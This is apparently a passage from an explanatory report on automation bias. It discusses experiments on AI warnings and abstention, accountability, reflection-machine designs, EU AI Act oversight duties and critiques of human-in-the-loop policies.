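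An example shows how the two effects might combine. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A cautious version declines the 30 it is least sure of, which include 12 of the 20 errors, and so gives 62 right answers and 8 wrong ones. If people accepted right and wrong advice equally often, at the rates in the experiment, they would accept this much:

| Users | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
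|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, AI always answers | 31 | 8 |
| Self-rated experts, AI sometimes declines | 33 | 4 |
| Others, AI always answers | 59 | 15 |
| Others, AI sometimes declines | 42 | 5 |

The self-rated experts gain on both counts. The others accept far fewer wrong answers but also 17 fewer right ones, and they have to answer 30 questions without help. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for a drug dose, but in general it depends on how well they do alone and how much damage a wrong answer does.

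### Warnings, and absorbing an AI's bias

Many chatbots carry a general notice that they can make mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments and also looked at what happened after the AI was gone. Participants pretended to be clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. The diagnosis depended on whether dark or light cells were more common.

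A biased AI labelled the first 60 pictures. It was always wrong about one kind of picture, such as those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and right about all the others. People then classified 25 more pictures without the AI. If they kept making its mistake, they had absorbed its bias.

In the first experiment, with 175 students, the researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave the last group no figure. In the second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, some participants saw a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment also had a group that read the warning but worked without AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of picture the AI got wrong.

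| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments look promising. In the first, all groups made similarly few mistakes on the pictures that the AI labelled correctly, so the information did not make people reject good advice. But the task was easy, and people had little reason to doubt a label they could see was right. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the error rate works better than emphasising accuracy, but the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant.

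The third experiment repeated the second, but this time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Warned people made eight times as many errors as people without AI. In the two experiments combined, the error rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it, so warnings may have a small effect.

The evidence that warnings stop people from absorbing the AI's bias is also mixed. After the AI was switched off in the third experiment, unwarned people made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, and warned people did not. Vicente and Matute take this to mean that the warning protected them. But the comparison that matters is between the warned and unwarned groups, which did not differ significantly. The second experiment gives better support, since warned people made about half as many errors as unwarned people after the AI was switched off. On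 ambiguous pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, warnings made no significant difference in the first two experiments.

Knowing how often a system errs also seems to give little protection. In the first experiment, the group given no figure followed the AI's errors most often, yet its later estimate of the error rate, 22%, was the closest to the true 17%. People need to know which answers are doubtful, and they can't tell that from an overall error rate.

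### Training and accountability

Practice at a task doesn't stop people from deferring to a machine that does it worse. Everyone in these experiments first had to classify at least five of six practice pictures correctly. People without AI then got 4% of the crucial pictures wrong, while people with a biased AI got about a third wrong.

Training might work better if it taught people how a particular tool fails. In some studies that Vicente and Matute cite, people who saw an AI fail at the start followed it less afterwards. But Beck and colleagues found that three bad suggestions at the start made no meaningful difference, and early failures can also put people off good advice. The quiz players in the study by Gor and colleagues learned which of two disagreeing agents to believe, and they heard the right answers as they played. None of these studies trained people on a tool's typical errors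 and then measured how much right and wrong advice they accepted, so such training is a reasonable idea with little direct evidence.

There is better evidence that accountability makes people check. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment that Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, in which people did several tasks at once with an automated aid. Those who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors than those accountable only for tracking a target or for nothing. Suspicion of the aid could explain fewer commission errors alone, but fewer errors of both kinds suggests that they watched the instruments more closely.

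The result also shows how accountability can backfire, because people put their effort into what they will have to answer for. Suppose a hospital requires doctors to give written reasons when they override its software but not when they agree with it. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that such rules make disagreement burdensome and turn the machine's output into the default. The annotation experiment, in which people flagged fewer errors when they had to type a correction, is consistent with this. A fairer rule would require reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the doctor agreed.

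### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues want decision software to include "epistemic friction", features that make people stop and think before they accept an output, and they discuss two designs.

A reflection machine asks the user questions. It might ask a doctor why the software recommended a diagnosis, point out that the patient is unusual, or prompt the doctor to consider a less likely disease. A defeater is a signal that a recommendation may be flawed. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind the recommendation, for example by noting that a scan is blurred. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different answer, such as blood results in the patient's record that fit another condition.

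Rebutting defeaters seem the more promising of the two against weak automation bias, because they show the person the neglected evidence. But they depend on a program that can find this evidence. If the program could reliably detect wrong recommendations, its makers could use it to correct them. Defeaters are therefore most useful where the program can find conflicting evidence but can't determine whether the recommendation is wrong.

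One objection to reflection machines is that people may trust the questioner too much. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that the machine asks questions rather than supplying facts, so people have less to accept uncritically. But a question can still mislead by steering attention towards one possibility. Jovchevski and colleagues also accept that neither design suits decisions that people must make in seconds, and that too many defeaters could overload users or teach them to dismiss every alert. Compulsory questions could become a formality, which they hope to prevent with unpredictable follow-up questions that depend on what the user writes. They also worry that over months of use, a person and a chatbot might settle into a comfortable routine.

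They report no experiment on either design. They cite a 2025 paper by Wingerter and colleagues which suggests that reflection features can strengthen users' critical abilities, but don't say whether it measured acceptance of right and wrong advice. *Is That Clear?* mentions a study in which questions that prompted people to reason about a chatbot's answers made them better at spotting flawed claims. In the plan experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, two reasonable kinds of question gave significantly different results, so the choice of question matters.

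### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people's credit. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
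- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the article calls "automation bias"
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system.

Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police, border and asylum authorities can be exempt.

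These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. The EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

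The warning experiments suggest that awareness of automation bias won't be enough. A company could put a sentence about it in a manual, as the researchers put one on a screen, and see little change. Other parts of the article could do more if regulators read the duty to make oversight effective as requiring evidence that overseers catch errors. Vicente and Matute, citing legal scholarship by Laux and by Lazcoz and de Hert, write that current laws don't define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need.

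The rule on two people is more specific, and it matters that they must check separately. Skitka's paired students watched the same screen with the same aid and caught no more errors than students working alone. Two officers who both see the machine's proposed match before comparing the faces could both make the same mistake. Their judgments would be more independent if each first had to pick the person out of several similar faces without knowing the machine's choice.

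### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In 2022 Ben Green argued that people can't oversee government algorithms in the way that policies expect, and that these policies therefore give governments a justification for using flawed or controversial systems. When such a system fails, the blame can fall on the person who was meant to check its decisions. Green proposed that public bodies should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it.

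The experiments support his first claim, with a qualification. People often fail to catch errors, but they can improve, as when pauses raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27% in cases where the AI was wrong. But a modest improvement may not make oversight worthwhile. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. An official who corrects a quarter of the wrong decisions and overturns one in twenty of the right ones fixes 25 errors and adds 45. The public would get 120 wrong decisions instead of 100, and would be assured that a human had checked them all.

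His second claim is harder to test, because it concerns what governments would have done without the policy. If they would have used the system anyway, a weak check may be better than none, as long as it corrects more decisions than it spoils. Defenders of the AI Act can also argue that it sets requirements for high-risk systems on accuracy, data quality and risk management as well as human oversight, so having a human overseer doesn't excuse a company from building a sound system.

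Another reply is that people affected by a grave decision are owed a human judgement, even if it doesn't reduce errors. Jovchevski and colleagues defend such a duty, but they think a human "rubber stamper" fails to meet it. They suggest that a mistake is more troubling when a person makes it by deferring to a machine than when it is made by a machine that people had openly put in charge. This reply supports real oversight, but it doesn't justify a government that has only put a person's name on a form.

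Green's proposal to test oversight in advance is practical, because researchers already know how to do it. An agency could run a trial on old cases, plant errors among the system's recommendations, and count how many errors its staff caught and how many correct recommendations they rejected. The staff would need the same workload as in the real job, since people with an hour for each case may catch errors they would miss in five minutes.
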